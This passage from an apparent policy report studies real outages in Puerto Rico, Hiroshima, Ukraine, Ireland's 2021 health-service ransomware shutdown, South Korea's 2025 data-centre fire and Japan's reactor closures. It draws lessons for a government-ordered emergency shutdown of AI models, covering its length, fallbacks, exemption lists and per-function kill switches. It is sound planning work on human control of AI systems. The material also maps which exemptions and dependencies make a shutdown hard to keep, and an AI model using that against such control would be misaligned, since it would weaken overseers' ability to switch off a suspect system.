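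Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in January and February 2018. They asked who had lived in each home, who had died and what services the household had lost. The answers implied a yearly death rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people between the hurricane and the end of 2017, compared with 8.8 in the same months of 2016. Across the whole population, the difference comes to 4,645 extra deaths. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the survey recorded only 38 deaths after the storm. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, since nobody was left to answer. Correcting for this raised the central estimate to 5,740.

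Researchers at George Washington University used death certificates to estimate deaths from the hurricane in *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* (2018), which the island's governor commissioned. They built a statistical model from deaths between 2010 and August 2017 to estimate how many people would have died without the hurricane. Between September 2017 and February 2018, 16,608 people died, an estimated 2,975 more than expected, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290. The government adopted 2,975 as the official toll.

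The second estimate is more precise, but it depends on how many people were still on the island. The researchers estimated that emigration had reduced the population by about 8%, so they lowered the number of deaths they expected. Without that adjustment, the excess would have been only 1,191. The two studies cover different periods, but they don't contradict each other, since 2,975 is well within the survey's interval.

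The causes of the deaths matter as much as the total for the dependence argument. In the survey, relatives attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. Of all households, 14.4% had trouble getting medicines, 9.5% had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity, and 8.6% found medical facilities closed. In the most remote areas, 8.8% could not reach the emergency number.

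Neither study isolates the effect of the blackout. Blocked roads, ruined homes and absent doctors also killed people, and a relative may not know whether earlier treatment would have saved someone. The certificate study did not assign causes to the extra deaths, but it found that the risk of death stayed above normal through February for people in the poorest municipalities and for older men, long after the wind and floods had passed. Months without reliable electricity and medical care are a plausible reason.

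According to the survey, households in Puerto Rico went an average of 84 days without electricity between the hurricane and the end of 2017. That is a resilience loss of 8,400 percent-days, which by a rough comparison is about 200 times Spain's. The outage lasted months longer.

### How a service becomes urgent

A simple formula shows why priorities change during an outage. If a service has a backup that lasts for a time B, and the outage lasts for a time D, the service is lost for

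$$L = \max(0,\; D - B)$$

Suppose a mobile mast has a four-hour battery, a hospital has fuel for three days (both figures are invented), and neither gets a delivery.

| Length of outage | Mast is down for | Hospital is down for |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12 hours | 0 |
| 7 days | 6 days 20 hours | 4 days |
| 90 days | 89 days 20 hours | 87 days |

A crew with one spare generator may have to choose between a phone mast with four hours of backup power and a hospital with three days of fuel. In a 16-hour outage, the crew should take the generator to the mast, because the hospital can run on its own fuel throughout. If the outage might last a week, the crew has to get the generator to the hospital by the third day, because the hospital is more important and was less urgent only while it had fuel. Once both backups have run out, it hardly matters that one lasted longer, and a delivery route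 for diesel is more useful than a bigger tank.

Stocks hide other needs in the same way during a short stoppage. Factories in Puerto Rico made much of the bagged saline that US hospitals use for drips. Stocks would have covered a stoppage of a few days, but hospitals on the mainland ran short for months after Hurricane Maria.

Some needs become less urgent over time because people adapt. They buy generators, find another clinic or move away, as many thousands of Puerto Ricans did. But adapting takes time, money and usually help from somewhere unaffected. People who rely on a medical machine at home may die before they can adapt.

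Puerto Rico also had a short blackout on 18 April 2018, when an excavator hit a transmission line and the entire island lost power again. Most customers were back within about a day. The grid was still fragile, but crews had to reconnect a line rather than rebuild the network as they had after the 2017 blackout.

### The length of an AI shutdown

Proposals to stop AI often specify which systems to shut down, but these cases suggest that the planned length matters just as much. By the resilience measure, an emergency shutdown that removed all of a service for one day would be a loss of 100 percent-days, while a narrower one that removed a tenth of it for 90 days would be a loss of 900. The measure might also overstate the harm of the one-day shutdown, if hospitals and banks could get through the day by postponing work.

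Staff overtime, postponed appointments and schedules printed before an AI shutdown are like a generator's diesel tank: they can cover a day or two, but they run out. An older AI model, or a paper system with enough trained staff, is more like a hydroelectric plant on a full river, because it can keep going. A government planning a shutdown of several months would need fallbacks that last. It would also need to be honest about the likely length, because if it announced a one-day stop and kept extending it, organisations might use up their reserves before they started to build replacements.

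Puerto Rico gives the dependence argument its strongest support so far, because thousands of people died after losing services that had no adequate fallback. But as in Japan, restoration was slow. AI may have better fallbacks than electricity, because people used to do many of the tasks it performs, whereas they cannot power a ventilator by working harder.

An operator can restart an AI model quickly, but the services that use it could take longer to recover. Staff might have to restore databases and logins, then check what had changed during the shutdown and enter the records kept on paper. If the shutdown had cut power to large data centres, grid operators would want to reconnect them in stages, because each uses a very large amount of power. If engineers relied on AI to run their recovery tools, they would need a way to begin without it, much like a black start.

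If AI systems were brought back in stages, officials could reconnect hospitals first, leave a suspect model off and have other systems do its work, as gas-fired stations did for solar plants in Spain. They would need to rehearse this process. In 2025, power plants required to restart on their own failed to do so, and a hospital that has never practised its plan for working without AI could fail too.

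## War damage in Hiroshima (1945) and Ukraine (since 2022)

In a war, unlike after a storm, the next attack may undo a repair. Russia began bombing Ukraine's power system heavily in October 2022, and for much of the time since then the country has had too little electricity, so its government has repeatedly had to choose who gets it. Hiroshima in 1945 is a simpler case, and it mainly shows how easily people can mistake the start of a recovery for a completed one.

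### Hiroshima

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. A small part of the city had electricity again by about the next day and trams within about three days, though popular accounts often say this of the city as a whole.

Power returned to some people in Hiroshima within two days of the bombing, while others waited until late November or longer. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, which draws on the regional power company's records, engineers patched up a substation and began supplying the Ujina district on 7 August. The City of Hiroshima gives the date as 8 August and notes that Ujina had not burned. By 20 August about 30% of the houses still standing had power, and the rest waited until as late as the end of November. That count excludes people whose houses were gone. One resident quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *The People's Lives* lived in a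 draughty hut with no electricity, where the family burned wood for light.

The trams that ran on 9 August covered a short stretch in the west of the city. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, they reached the central district of Hatchobori on 7 September and Ujina on 12 October, and a typhoon and a flood delayed the work that autumn. Water took longest to restore and did not reach the outer edges of the city until April 1946. According to a declassified US damage report in the National Security Archive, the underground mains had only minor damage, but falling buildings had snapped the pipes that connected them to the mains.

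At least one bank reopened on 8 August. MLIT's *Former Bank of Japan Hiroshima Branch*, a history from Japan's infrastructure and tourism ministry, explains that the building and the cash in its vault had survived, but many of the records that identified customers had not. That made even simple transactions risky. The manager opened anyway, while his superiors in Tokyo were still debating what to do. The bank could offer a basic service without many of the records it would normally have considered essential, because the manager was willing to accept more mistakes.

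### How Ukraine shares out its electricity

Ukraine exported electricity before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Green Deal Ukraina, an energy research project, estimates that attacks had cut the country's generating capacity from 38 gigawatts to 16 by November 2024. Demand on a cold winter day can reach 18.5 gigawatts. Attacks have also damaged power lines and substations, so some regions run short even when others have electricity to spare.

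When there is too little, the grid operators cut customers off in turn. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2025) describes a system in which the customers in each region belong to one of six groups, known as queues:

1. Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the national grid, works out how many queues have to be off in each region at each hour. The number can include half a queue.
2. The local distribution companies decide which queues those will be and publish a timetable.
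3. They agree the timetable with the regional military administration, the body that governs the region in wartime.
4. A state inspectorate checks that the companies are sharing the cuts fairly.

If the network suddenly becomes overloaded, dispatchers order emergency cuts and the timetable no longer applies.

The number of queues translates into hours without power. If *q* queues are off at any moment, and the schedule is in force for *T* hours a day, the average customer in the rota loses power for

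$$H = T \times \frac{q}{6}$$

When cuts run around the clock, one queue means four hours a day without power and four queues mean sixteen. The news digest *Укренерго запроваджує погодинні графіки відключень електроенергії з 1 жовтня* (h.ua, 2026) gives about two hours for half a queue, which matches this rate if the cuts run all day.

People have complained from the beginning that the power cuts are unfair. In November 2022 НКРЕКП, the national energy regulator, wrote to the distribution companies about cases in which one house lost power several times a day while the house next door kept it for days. LB.ua's *No justice in sight* (2025) reported that some areas were going without power for ten hours a day while others had no cuts. The ministry attributes the regional differences to the limited amount of power the grid can carry over hundreds of kilometres, which means that switching off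 a town in an unaffected region might not help a city on the other side of the country.

### Who is exempt

Some users stay connected during the rolling blackouts. The ministry lists water utilities, heating plants, hospitals and defence companies. Each regional military administration approves the list of exempt sites in its region, so who counts as critical is largely decided locally. But a government resolution of May 2024, summarised by Profpressa, names the eligible categories, such as fuel and energy facilities and public hospitals, and grants priority only up to a set minimum load. A hospital might thus have a right to enough power for its operating theatres but not for the whole building.

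Companies that import electricity under certain government rules are also exempt from the cuts. In March 2026 the government added an exemption for power lines on which small local generators supply at least 80% of the consumers (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, 2026). It did this to encourage people to build such generators. Distribution companies have to check that each line still qualifies.

Many households have been exempt from blackouts by accident, because they share a line with a hospital or a pumping station. Telishevska, in *Even during blackouts, DTEK will not turn off electricity for 10%*, reports figures from the power company DTEK for the region around Kyiv. During one winter, 246,000 consumers, or 23% of the total, were on lines that the company could not switch off. By the next winter, it had reduced the number to 114,000, or 10.5%. The company's regional head said that reducing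 it further would mean rebuilding the region's power supply.

The list has also left out places that plainly belonged on it. In the western region of Lviv, only six of 36 important medical facilities had registered as critical, and the other 30 lost power when the cuts came. In Ukrinform's *Kozytskyi explains why some critical infrastructure facilities in Lviv left without power*, the head of the regional administration blamed the facilities' managers. Only 42 of the region's 100 municipal utility sites were on the list. As with Britain's list of protected sites, a site that needed power was protected only if someone had registered it.

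### The attempts to shorten the list

By the end of 2025, the bigger complaint was that too many users had got onto the list. Ukrainian News Agency's *In Ukraine, circuses, theaters, gyms, and large shopping centers now included* quotes two energy experts. Hennadii Riabtsev said local authorities had classed circuses, theatres and gyms as critical. Volodymyr Omelchenko, of the Razumkov Centre think tank, said more than 3,000 of over 5,000 listed enterprises were hard to justify. Neither explained how he had judged them, and different lists are easy to confuse. For example, Dancor, a local news site, quotes the head of Ukrenergo on a separate group of more than 5,500 enterprises that suppliers may not cut off even for unpaid bills.

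The government had known about the problem for at least two years, according to *There were 4 queues*, an analysis by the news site LIGA.net. It had tried to fix it in 2024, when the state inspectorate reviewed the lists region by region. Nordot quotes the inspectorate's head as saying that many regions had removed dozens of sites and some more than a hundred. Either the review missed many sites or more were added later.

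A much more forceful review began in December 2025. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy quoted the acting energy minister as saying that the Cabinet's resolution was meant partly to "help reduce social tension among household consumers". Regions had two days to check their lists, which Riabtsev called practically impossible. On 16 December, the ministry reported that the review could free at least 800 megawatts. The review had removed users that needed less than 100 kilowatts and sites whose connections also supplied many other consumers. Removing sites with shared connections dealt with the accidental exemptions, but it also took protection away from any of those sites that needed it.

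Komersant Ukrainian's *There will be more light* (2025) reported that the prime minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, then promised to redirect up to 1 gigawatt to the population by 24 December. LIGA.net's headline suggested that households facing four queues would now face three and a half, or two fewer hours without power each day. By 10 January 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Svyrydenko*, officials had moved the delisted sites onto the ordinary schedules and released 911 megawatts, about 5% of peak winter demand.

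It is harder to say how much this helped households. A site that loses its exemption still uses electricity whenever its queue has power, so "released" overstates what everyone else gains. Suppose a hypothetical region needs 1,600 megawatts and has only 1,000. If 400 megawatts of the demand is exempt, the other 1,200 bears the whole shortage of 600. The average outage, in hours per day, is 24 times the shortage divided by the demand that shares it.

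| Invented region | Shortage (MW) | Demand sharing the cuts (MW) | Hours off per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 1,200 | 12.0 |
| Users of 100 MW lose their exemption and join the rota | 600 | 1,300 | 11.1 |
| The same users leave the grid and run on generators | 500 | 1,200 | 10.0 |
| Instead, users of another 100 MW become exempt | 600 | 1,100 | 13.1 |

Everyone else's daily outages would be 55 minutes shorter if the delisted users joined the rota, and two hours shorter if they used their own generators instead. The government's next step was closer to the second option. On 9 February 2026 the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, announced another revision to the rationing. Hospitals, water utilities and social services would keep absolute priority, and other institutions would gradually switch to generators that the state would provide, according to NV's *Government to further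 revise power rationing to ease restrictions on households*.

UNN's *Additional 911 MW of capacity released into the general grid* reported that Svyrydenko's government credited the first review with keeping the outage schedules stable in colder weather. But that same January, the head of the electricity supplier YASNO said the country had four and a half to five queues off and more than 16 hours a day without power, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian energy company CEO* (2026). New attacks and hard frost outweighed whatever the review had saved, so households could not have noticed its effect even if it had shortened the cuts.

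In August 2026 the government changed the procedure to require regions to draw up separate lists for winter and summer, because a heating plant that is critical in January may be idle in July. Regions had until 28 August to approve the new lists, and Delo.ua reported that the winter list would apply from 1 October to 31 March. The inspectorate had planned seasonal lists as early as 2024.

### What kept services running

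An exemption from scheduled power cuts doesn't help if a missile has destroyed the substation, so critical services in Ukraine have also needed backups. Hospitals and waterworks have installed generators, and the railways keep diesel locomotives for sections where electric trains have no power. Mobile masts usually draw electricity from the same lines as the homes around them, so operators have added batteries and generators. Since November 2022 the authorities have also opened thousands of public shelters, called Points of Invincibility, where people can get warm and charge their phones. Many have satellite internet links, which work when the local network is down.

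These measures worked, though not perfectly. CSS (2024), a security research centre at ETH Zurich, concluded that Ukraine had kept essential services going, in many cases at a reduced level, and that foreign help had been pivotal. Riabtsev (2026), in *Ukraine's Energy Sector in February 2026*, quotes a similar assessment, which describes the measures as "in many cases improvised, rather than the result of long-term planning".

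Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of Ukrenergo, told the news site hromadske that Ukraine could have been much better prepared for the winter of 2025–26 if it had built more small power plants spread around the country. Ukraine still relied on large Soviet-era stations, where two or three accurate hits can remove 0.5 to 1.5 gigawatts at once.

### The autumn of 2026

Russia launched its first large combined attack of the new season on the night of 30 September 2026, and scheduled power cuts returned to several regions the next day. The cuts, which rotate among groups of customers called queues, were mild at first, with half a queue off at any one time over eight hours, or about 40 minutes per customer. By 10 October, Ukrenergo was ordering one to two queues off from six in the morning until midnight (Карп'як, *«Укренерго» анонсувало графіки вимкнень світла на 10 жовтня*), which works out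 at three to six hours per customer.

On 3 November, one of the war's largest attacks on Ukraine's energy system left Kyiv without water (Mukhina, *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine's energy system*, 2026). Experts told NV that strikes had destroyed all the generating capacity inside the city (*Why autumn Russian strikes are already cutting power, subway runs, and water*, 2026). Water utilities failed even though everyone gives them high priority. Later that month, the government was preparing to provide backup power for waterworks and sewage systems and to deliver water by road, UNN reported.

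By 11 November, between one and a half and four queues were off at any given time, depending on the region, which meant 6 to 16 hours a day without power (UNN, *11 ноября в Украине графики будут действовать круглосуточно*). Two weeks later, LB.ua cited Ukrenergo's figure of up to 16 hours in some regions. These hours cover only the scheduled cuts. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that almost 700,000 families had no electricity on 14 November. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*, reported that repairs near the capital were taking four days while the strikes continued.

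*A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor*, a survey of 170 people in Kyiv by the news site Texty, found that power, water and heating often fail at different times. A flat can have electricity but no running water or working lift. Power may come back briefly and then go off again for 12 hours or more, which makes even laundry hard to plan. The respondents were readers who chose to answer, so they may have had more trouble than most residents.

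### Exemptions from an AI shutdown

Ukraine has left millions of people without electricity for much of the day, for months at a time, while trying to keep hospitals and waterworks supplied. War damage forced these cuts, so they are better evidence about exemptions than about political will. Any long AI shutdown would probably include exemptions too. Governments that cut off the internet have also exempted some users, and certain infrastructure operators regained access early after the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026.

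The Ukrainian list probably grew because each addition looked harmless. In the invented region above, exempting one gym that uses 100 kilowatts would lengthen everyone else's outage by less than four seconds a day. The gym's owner would have a strong reason to ask, the local official would have little reason to refuse, and nobody else would notice. Exempting a thousand such gyms would add 65 minutes a day. If an AI shutdown lasted, its list of exemptions would grow in the same way. A payroll company could truthfully point out that people need their wages, and a food distributor could say the same of food.

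Ministers put off shortening the list for two years, but once they decided to do it, they removed hundreds of megawatts within weeks. They had to shorten it again in February and August. The dependence argument is therefore right that there will be pressure for exemptions, but wrong if it includes the claim that exemptions can only accumulate.

An AI shutdown may not correct itself as well, however. When a circus gets electricity that households could have used, households complain and ministers have something to gain by listening. Software isn't scarce in that way. If a bank keeps its AI model, the shop next door loses nothing directly, and its owner is more likely to ask for the same exemption than to object to the bank's. Another exemption would add some danger, but people wouldn't notice it as they notice a scheduled power cut. A power grid can also tolerate a few undeserving users, whereas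 even one running copy of a sufficiently dangerous AI system might be too many.

In other respects, exemptions would be easier to control with AI than with electricity. A distribution company can't cut off the houses on a hospital's line and keep the hospital supplied without rewiring the area, but an AI company can usually block one customer's account and leave another's open. A government could also copy the better parts of Ukraine's rules by limiting each exemption to the functions that keep people alive, as the minimum load does for electricity, and making it lapse after six months unless it is approved again.

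A government shutting down AI would have to avoid penalising organisations that had a good fallback. If they lost their exemption first, as Shmyhal's plan implied, managers would have a reason not to build one. Ukraine responded by supplying generators to the institutions it took off its exemption list and rewarding areas that produced their own power. The equivalent for AI would be to pay for staff training and older systems before a shutdown. The government would also need to draw up its list of exempt organisations before then. In Lviv, 30 medical facilities found out that they weren't on the list when the power went off.

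## Computer systems lost in Ireland (2021) and South Korea (2025)

A hospital can lose access to patient records even when it has electricity. In May 2021 Ireland's public health service switched off its whole computer network to contain a criminal cyberattack. In September 2025 a fire at a state data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, stopped 709 government systems. The Irish case resembles an emergency shutdown of AI more closely than any earthquake or blackout does, because the people running a critical service chose to turn off a system it relied on, thinking that leaving it on would be worse.

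### Seven hours to switch off a health service's computers

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health care, with 54 acute hospitals, about 4,000 sites and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. In March 2021 someone on its staff opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email, which let a criminal group into the network. Eight weeks later the group set off ransomware, software that scrambles an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from the accounting firm, gives the timetable for 14 May:

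1. At 01:00 the ransomware began to run.
2. At 02:50 hospitals started to report that systems were failing.
3. At 04:36 technicians found scrambled files in the HSE's data centre, and five minutes later they declared a critical incident.
4. At 05:10 network specialists held an emergency call and decided to cut all connections within the health network and to the internet.
5. At 08:30 the national crisis team met for the first time.
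6. By 10:00 the HSE had switched off all its systems.

The HSE decided to disconnect the network less than three hours after the first report, before the crisis team had met. The chief operating officer and the chief information officer decided to switch off the servers as well. PwC found no document that gave anyone the authority to do this, and some hospitals complained that the order ignored how much they relied on national systems. PwC still judged it the most pragmatic choice. The network had no internal barriers, so the HSE could not isolate the infected parts and leave the rest running.

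The ransomware had already caused much of what doctors lost that morning, since managers estimated that it had encrypted 80% of the HSE's systems. But the shutdown also cut off systems that still worked. The office that reimburses family doctors and pharmacists turned off its own computers after a warning. The national laboratory that screens newborns' blood lost its database because of the shutdown at a linked site, as O'Grady reported in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*. Staff treated all data as compromised until someone proved otherwise, according to *The Impact of the Cyberattack on Radiology Systems in Ireland* (2021).

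This is good evidence that managers will shut down working systems within hours when they can see damage spreading. But as with the gas leaks in Kobe, nobody had to argue that the danger was real.

### Working on paper

Emergency departments stayed open, the ambulance service was unaffected, and the online system for COVID-19 vaccinations was down for only a few hours. But on the first morning, 31 of the 54 hospitals announced they were cancelling at least some services, including outpatient clinics, scans, radiotherapy, certain laboratory tests and planned operations. The hospital group around Limerick cancelled about 10,000 appointments and procedures, according to an answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021). BreakingNews.ie reported about 20,000 cancellations at a group of seven hospitals in the west and north-west. At the children's hospitals, day cases fell by 28% in May and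 21% in June (Medical Independent, 2021).

Doctors now ordered blood tests on handwritten forms, which someone carried to the laboratory, where staff typed in the details. The results came back in much the same way. Staff kept track of beds on whiteboards. At one hospital, staff could not look up appointments, so they didn't know what to do with patients who arrived without their appointment letters. One patient had already had an operation when a surgeon, thinking it was still due, rang the family doctor to ask where the patient was.

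*Dealing with digital paralysis* (Keogh et al., 2024) measured the effect on a cancer centre by comparing departmental logs from Cork University Hospital for the 120 days after the attack with the hospital's earlier records.

| Service at the Cork cancer centre | Effect of the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Outpatient activity | down 50% |
| Biochemistry tests | down 75%, or 2,250 samples a day |
| Haematology tests | down 90%, or 2,700 samples a day |
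| Radiology | down 90% |
| Reports on tissue samples | 15 days instead of 7 |
| Radiotherapy | stopped, interrupting treatment for 113 patients |

The laboratories were the only departments with a contingency plan, because they had been through computer failures before, but they still lost most of their capacity. As far as PwC could tell, the attackers had not tampered with medical devices, so the bottleneck was probably getting orders to the machines and results back to the wards. A paper procedure can keep the most urgent tests going but still be far too slow for the rest.

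Hospitals could not run radiotherapy on paper, because a patient's treatment plan is a computer file. Without that file, a hospital could not safely continue the treatment unless it took new scans. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* explains that radiotherapy departments had gone paperless because they handle such large sets of images and plans. Private hospitals, which the attack had not reached, scanned and treated some of the patients. In Cork, the median gap in treatment was six days for the highest-priority patients and ten for the others.

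The parts of the health service that had never stopped using paper records arguably coped best. Community clinics often still had paper charts and adapted quickly. The four maternity hospitals with electronic records also switched to paper, but their new charts lacked patients' histories. Their plans had covered only short interruptions, such as a software upgrade. Some staff elsewhere had never worked on paper and risked missing information because they didn't know where to find it on the page.

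A paper fallback therefore needs forms, people who know how to use them, and a readable copy of the existing records. Staff can improvise a form in an afternoon and learn to use it within days, with some mistakes, but they can't recreate a woman's medical history while she is in labour.

Doctors also needed legal protection. On 21 May, a week into the shutdown, the State Claims Agency confirmed that its indemnity scheme covered clinicians making decisions without the usual scans and test results. A hospital that loses a diagnostic AI system might face the same problem if its staff fear being blamed for working without it.

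### Delay that outlasts the outage

Working on paper became harder as the weeks went by. Most of the workarounds suited a brief failure of a single system, and the staff were already tired after more than a year of the pandemic. Within five days managers were worried about burnout among the people running the response. *A resilient workforce*, a study of the staff's experience, concluded that staff had made up for weak systems and that doing so had been very hard on them.

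Every day on paper also added records that somebody would have to type in later. Suppose staff write *a* records a day during an outage of *D* days, and afterwards can enter *c* of them a day on top of their normal work. The disruption then lasts

$$T = D + \frac{aD}{c}$$

In an invented example, staff write 1,000 paper records a day during a 30-day outage, then enter 250 of them a day into the restored system. Clearing the backlog takes another 120 days, so the whole disruption lasts 150 days. In practice it may take longer, because keeping records on paper produces duplicates and contradictions that someone has to investigate.

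Ireland's recovery fits this pattern. In Cork, email was back by day 28, but staff did not clear the reporting and data storage backlogs until about day 210. In July, two months after the attack, the Limerick group still had five teams typing in records. The loss of HSE email also caused delays outside health care, because it slowed the registration of births, which held up child benefit payments and passports.

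### Harm to patients

Nobody has established how many Irish patients the shutdown harmed. PwC found little usable data, partly because many records were still on paper and partly because COVID-19 and staff shortages were also disrupting care. Keogh and colleagues could count missing blood tests much more easily than they could measure how a ten-day gap in cancer treatment affected a patient.

Research on attacks elsewhere gives some idea of the danger. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of case studies and social media posts, describes a study by Pham and colleagues of hospitals near one that ransomware had disabled. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it. These percentages may rest on very few patients, since one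 survivor out of 22 is 4.5%, but the fall is large enough to take seriously.

The patients in the cardiac arrest study were at hospitals whose own computers worked, so a count of the harm from an attack should also include patients at nearby hospitals. When one hospital is attacked, ambulances may take its patients to others nearby, which become crowded. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* cites research showing that nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on American hospitals affected care in some way, and that the attacks also disrupted neighbouring emergency departments. In a nationwide shutdown there may be no unaffected hospital to take the overflow. Ireland had its private hospitals, but they could not replace the whole public system.

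The evidence from England is harder to interpret. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in the National Health Service in 2017. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a statistical study of English hospitals, found that the mortality index that year was 7.3 points higher in hospitals that were more affected (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1), after adjusting for factors such as staffing and bed occupancy. This effect seems suspiciously large for a disruption that lasted about a week. Hospitals with neglected computers may have had other problems that raised their death rates. The study was also mainly about data sharing, for which it found no such link.

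### The order in which Irish systems returned

The HSE had more than 1,000 applications and no complete list of them. Its emergency plans covered storms, epidemics and serious accidents, and assumed the computers would keep working. One person involved told PwC that this was "a failure of imagination". For the first few days, technicians had to find out what each application did, who owned it and which other systems it needed, sometimes by asking the companies that had sold it.

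The teams began with the system that checks users' identities, which almost everything else required, and with seven clinical applications on a list the HSE had made to comply with European security rules. The medical imaging system was among the first to return, starting at one large hospital. After moving into a shared coordination centre on 21 May, the teams stopped restoring applications one at a time and tried to restore whole clinical services, with everything each service needed.

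Officials reported some applications as restored when they were running but staff could not yet use them. For example, delays in restoring login software held up access to the patient administration system for more than two weeks. National systems also took priority over local ones, so clinics with unusual software and few technicians of their own waited longest. Community services relied on some of that software to keep in touch with patients and carers.

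The recovery also depended a good deal on luck. The government refused to pay a ransom, but the attackers posted the key anyway on 20 May. PwC thought that without it the HSE would probably have taken considerably longer to recover and lost some data permanently, because the ransomware had scrambled some backups and technicians had copied data to offline tape only occasionally.

| Date in 2021 | Servers unscrambled | Applications restored |
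|---|---|---|
| 14 June | 47% | 51% |
| 20 July | 94% | 86% |
| 17 August | 100% | 95% |
| 21 September | 100% | 99% (1,075 of 1,087) |

If we start from zero on 14 May and draw straight lines between these points, the resilience loss is about 3,800 percent-days, equivalent to 38 days with no applications. But this curve measures computers, and patients' experience didn't match it. The curve was at zero on the first day, though emergency departments were treating people. Almost four months later, more than 95% of servers and devices were back, but many X-ray appointments were still cancelled and staff could not access their email, according to the BBC's *HSE cyber-attack*.

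Some of the delay was deliberate, as it was with the gas supply in Kobe. The HSE resisted pressure to switch everything back on at once and required every device to pass security checks before rejoining the network. On 25 May it banned internet access from all its systems, and the website where people apply for free medical care did not get its connection back until 4 July. Despite the checks, staff reconnected at least one suspect machine before anyone had cleared it.

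One hospital got its systems back early by hiring an outside firm, which confirmed that the ransomware had not affected them. It was able to provide critical radiotherapy within the first week. The hospital was exempted because its systems were found to be safe, whereas the British and Ukrainian lists protect electricity users mostly on the basis of need. This exemption was possible because experts could check for the ransomware, which they might not be able to do for a dangerous AI model.

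### The fire in Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service runs the data centres behind South Korea's digital government. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers were replacing lithium-ion batteries in a fifth-floor server room at its headquarters when one of the batteries gave off sparks. The fire took nearly 22 hours to put out. By the first count, it had stopped 647 systems, 436 for the public and 211 internal, according to The Korea Times (2025). They included Government24, the main website for official documents and applications. The automatic reporting of infectious diseases also stopped across the country.

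Officials had the wrong count of lost systems for almost two weeks because the software that tracked them was in the same building as the systems. They corrected the total to 709 on 9 October, after technicians restored that software, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

The government sorts its systems into four grades, with the most important and most heavily used in grade 1. Asia Business Daily's reports for 13, 17, 24 and 31 October show how many systems in each grade were running again.

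| Grade | Systems | 13 October | 17 October | 24 October | 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 68 | 51.5% | 60.3% | 76.5% | – |
| 3 | 261 | – | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |
| 4 | 340 | – | 40.9% | 62.4% | – |
| All | 709 | 40.1% | 50.4% | 67.8% | 89.0% |

Systems in higher grades recovered faster on average. But three weeks after the fire, nine of the 40 most important systems were still down, while 139 of the least important were running. Between 13 and 17 October, technicians restored 73 systems, none of them in grade 1. Earlier that month, the number of restored grade 1 systems stayed at 22 while the websites for a farming census and a 2020 economic census came back (Asia Business Daily). The national law database, a grade 1 system, still appeared in news about the recovery on 21 October, 25 days after the fire.

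The most likely explanation is physical damage. The fire directly damaged 96 systems. The other 551 on the original list were not directly damaged, and the government planned to restart them in sequence (Asia Business Daily). Grading changed the order of the work, but destroyed machines were still harder to restore than working ones, so a minor website on an intact server could return long before an important database on a burnt one. Some systems had to move to another city. As of 31 October, 14 were still waiting to transfer to a centre in Daegu.

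A copy running in another city would have helped the important systems more than a high place in the recovery queue. BizHankook's *Fire at the National Information Resources Service* criticised the weak disaster recovery arrangements and noted that only about half of the grade 1 systems were back on the sixth day. Lee's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (2025) described major gaps in the government's backups. The fire destroyed the G-Drive, a government cloud drive where civil servants had stored working files, and those files were lost permanently because there was no copy outside the building.

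The published figures are counts of systems, so they are little help in judging how well offices managed by hand. That probably depended on the task. A clerk can accept an application on paper but can't check it against a register that is offline. Irish maternity hospitals had the same problem when they had charts but no histories. Ireland recovered most of its data with the decryption key, but manual work could not recover the files on South Korea's G-Drive.

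### Preparing for a digital shutdown

Both countries lost their inventories of computer systems along with the systems themselves. In Ireland the antivirus records were scrambled and there were no offline copies of the network diagrams. In South Korea officials could not count the missing systems. A government that wanted to shut down AI would need a list of which services use which models and what happens to each service without them. The list would have to be stored separately from those systems, preferably on paper. Compiling it during the emergency would take up the first days, when mistakes are most dangerous.

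The Irish shutdown was so broad because the network had no internal barriers. A hospital could face the same problem with AI if one software system handled its records, appointments and diagnosis, with no way to turn off the AI alone. If each AI function had its own switch, and staff had tested the switches, the hospital could turn off a suspect model and keep everything else running.

An AI shutdown that left ordinary records available would be much milder than the 2021 shutdown in Ireland. A doctor who loses an AI assistant but keeps the patient's history, scans and test results is far better off than one with a blank chart. The two shutdowns would be more alike if a government cut power to whole data centres, because many of them hold ordinary records as well as AI models. They would also be more alike if staff had lost the ability to work without AI, which might happen unnoticed while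 the AI is available.

The HSE's specialists disconnected a national health service's computer systems in a few hours, which was too little time to train staff to use paper charts or to print the records of every patient due for treatment that week.

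## Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after 2011

Japan's reactor closures after 2011 are a better test than the Irish health service's loss of its computers of whether a society can give up, for years, a technology that a critical service relies on. The health service wanted its computers back as soon as they were safe, but the Japanese public was divided over whether to bring the reactors back at all. Until 2011 reactors generated about 30% of the country's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*, and planners expected at least 40% by 2017. Then the tsunami of 11 March cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Several reactor cores melted, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped. Fourteen months after the tsunami, every reactor in Japan was off.

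| Date | Japan's reactors |
|---|---|
| Before 11 March 2011 | 54 in the fleet |
| 5 May 2012 | none running |
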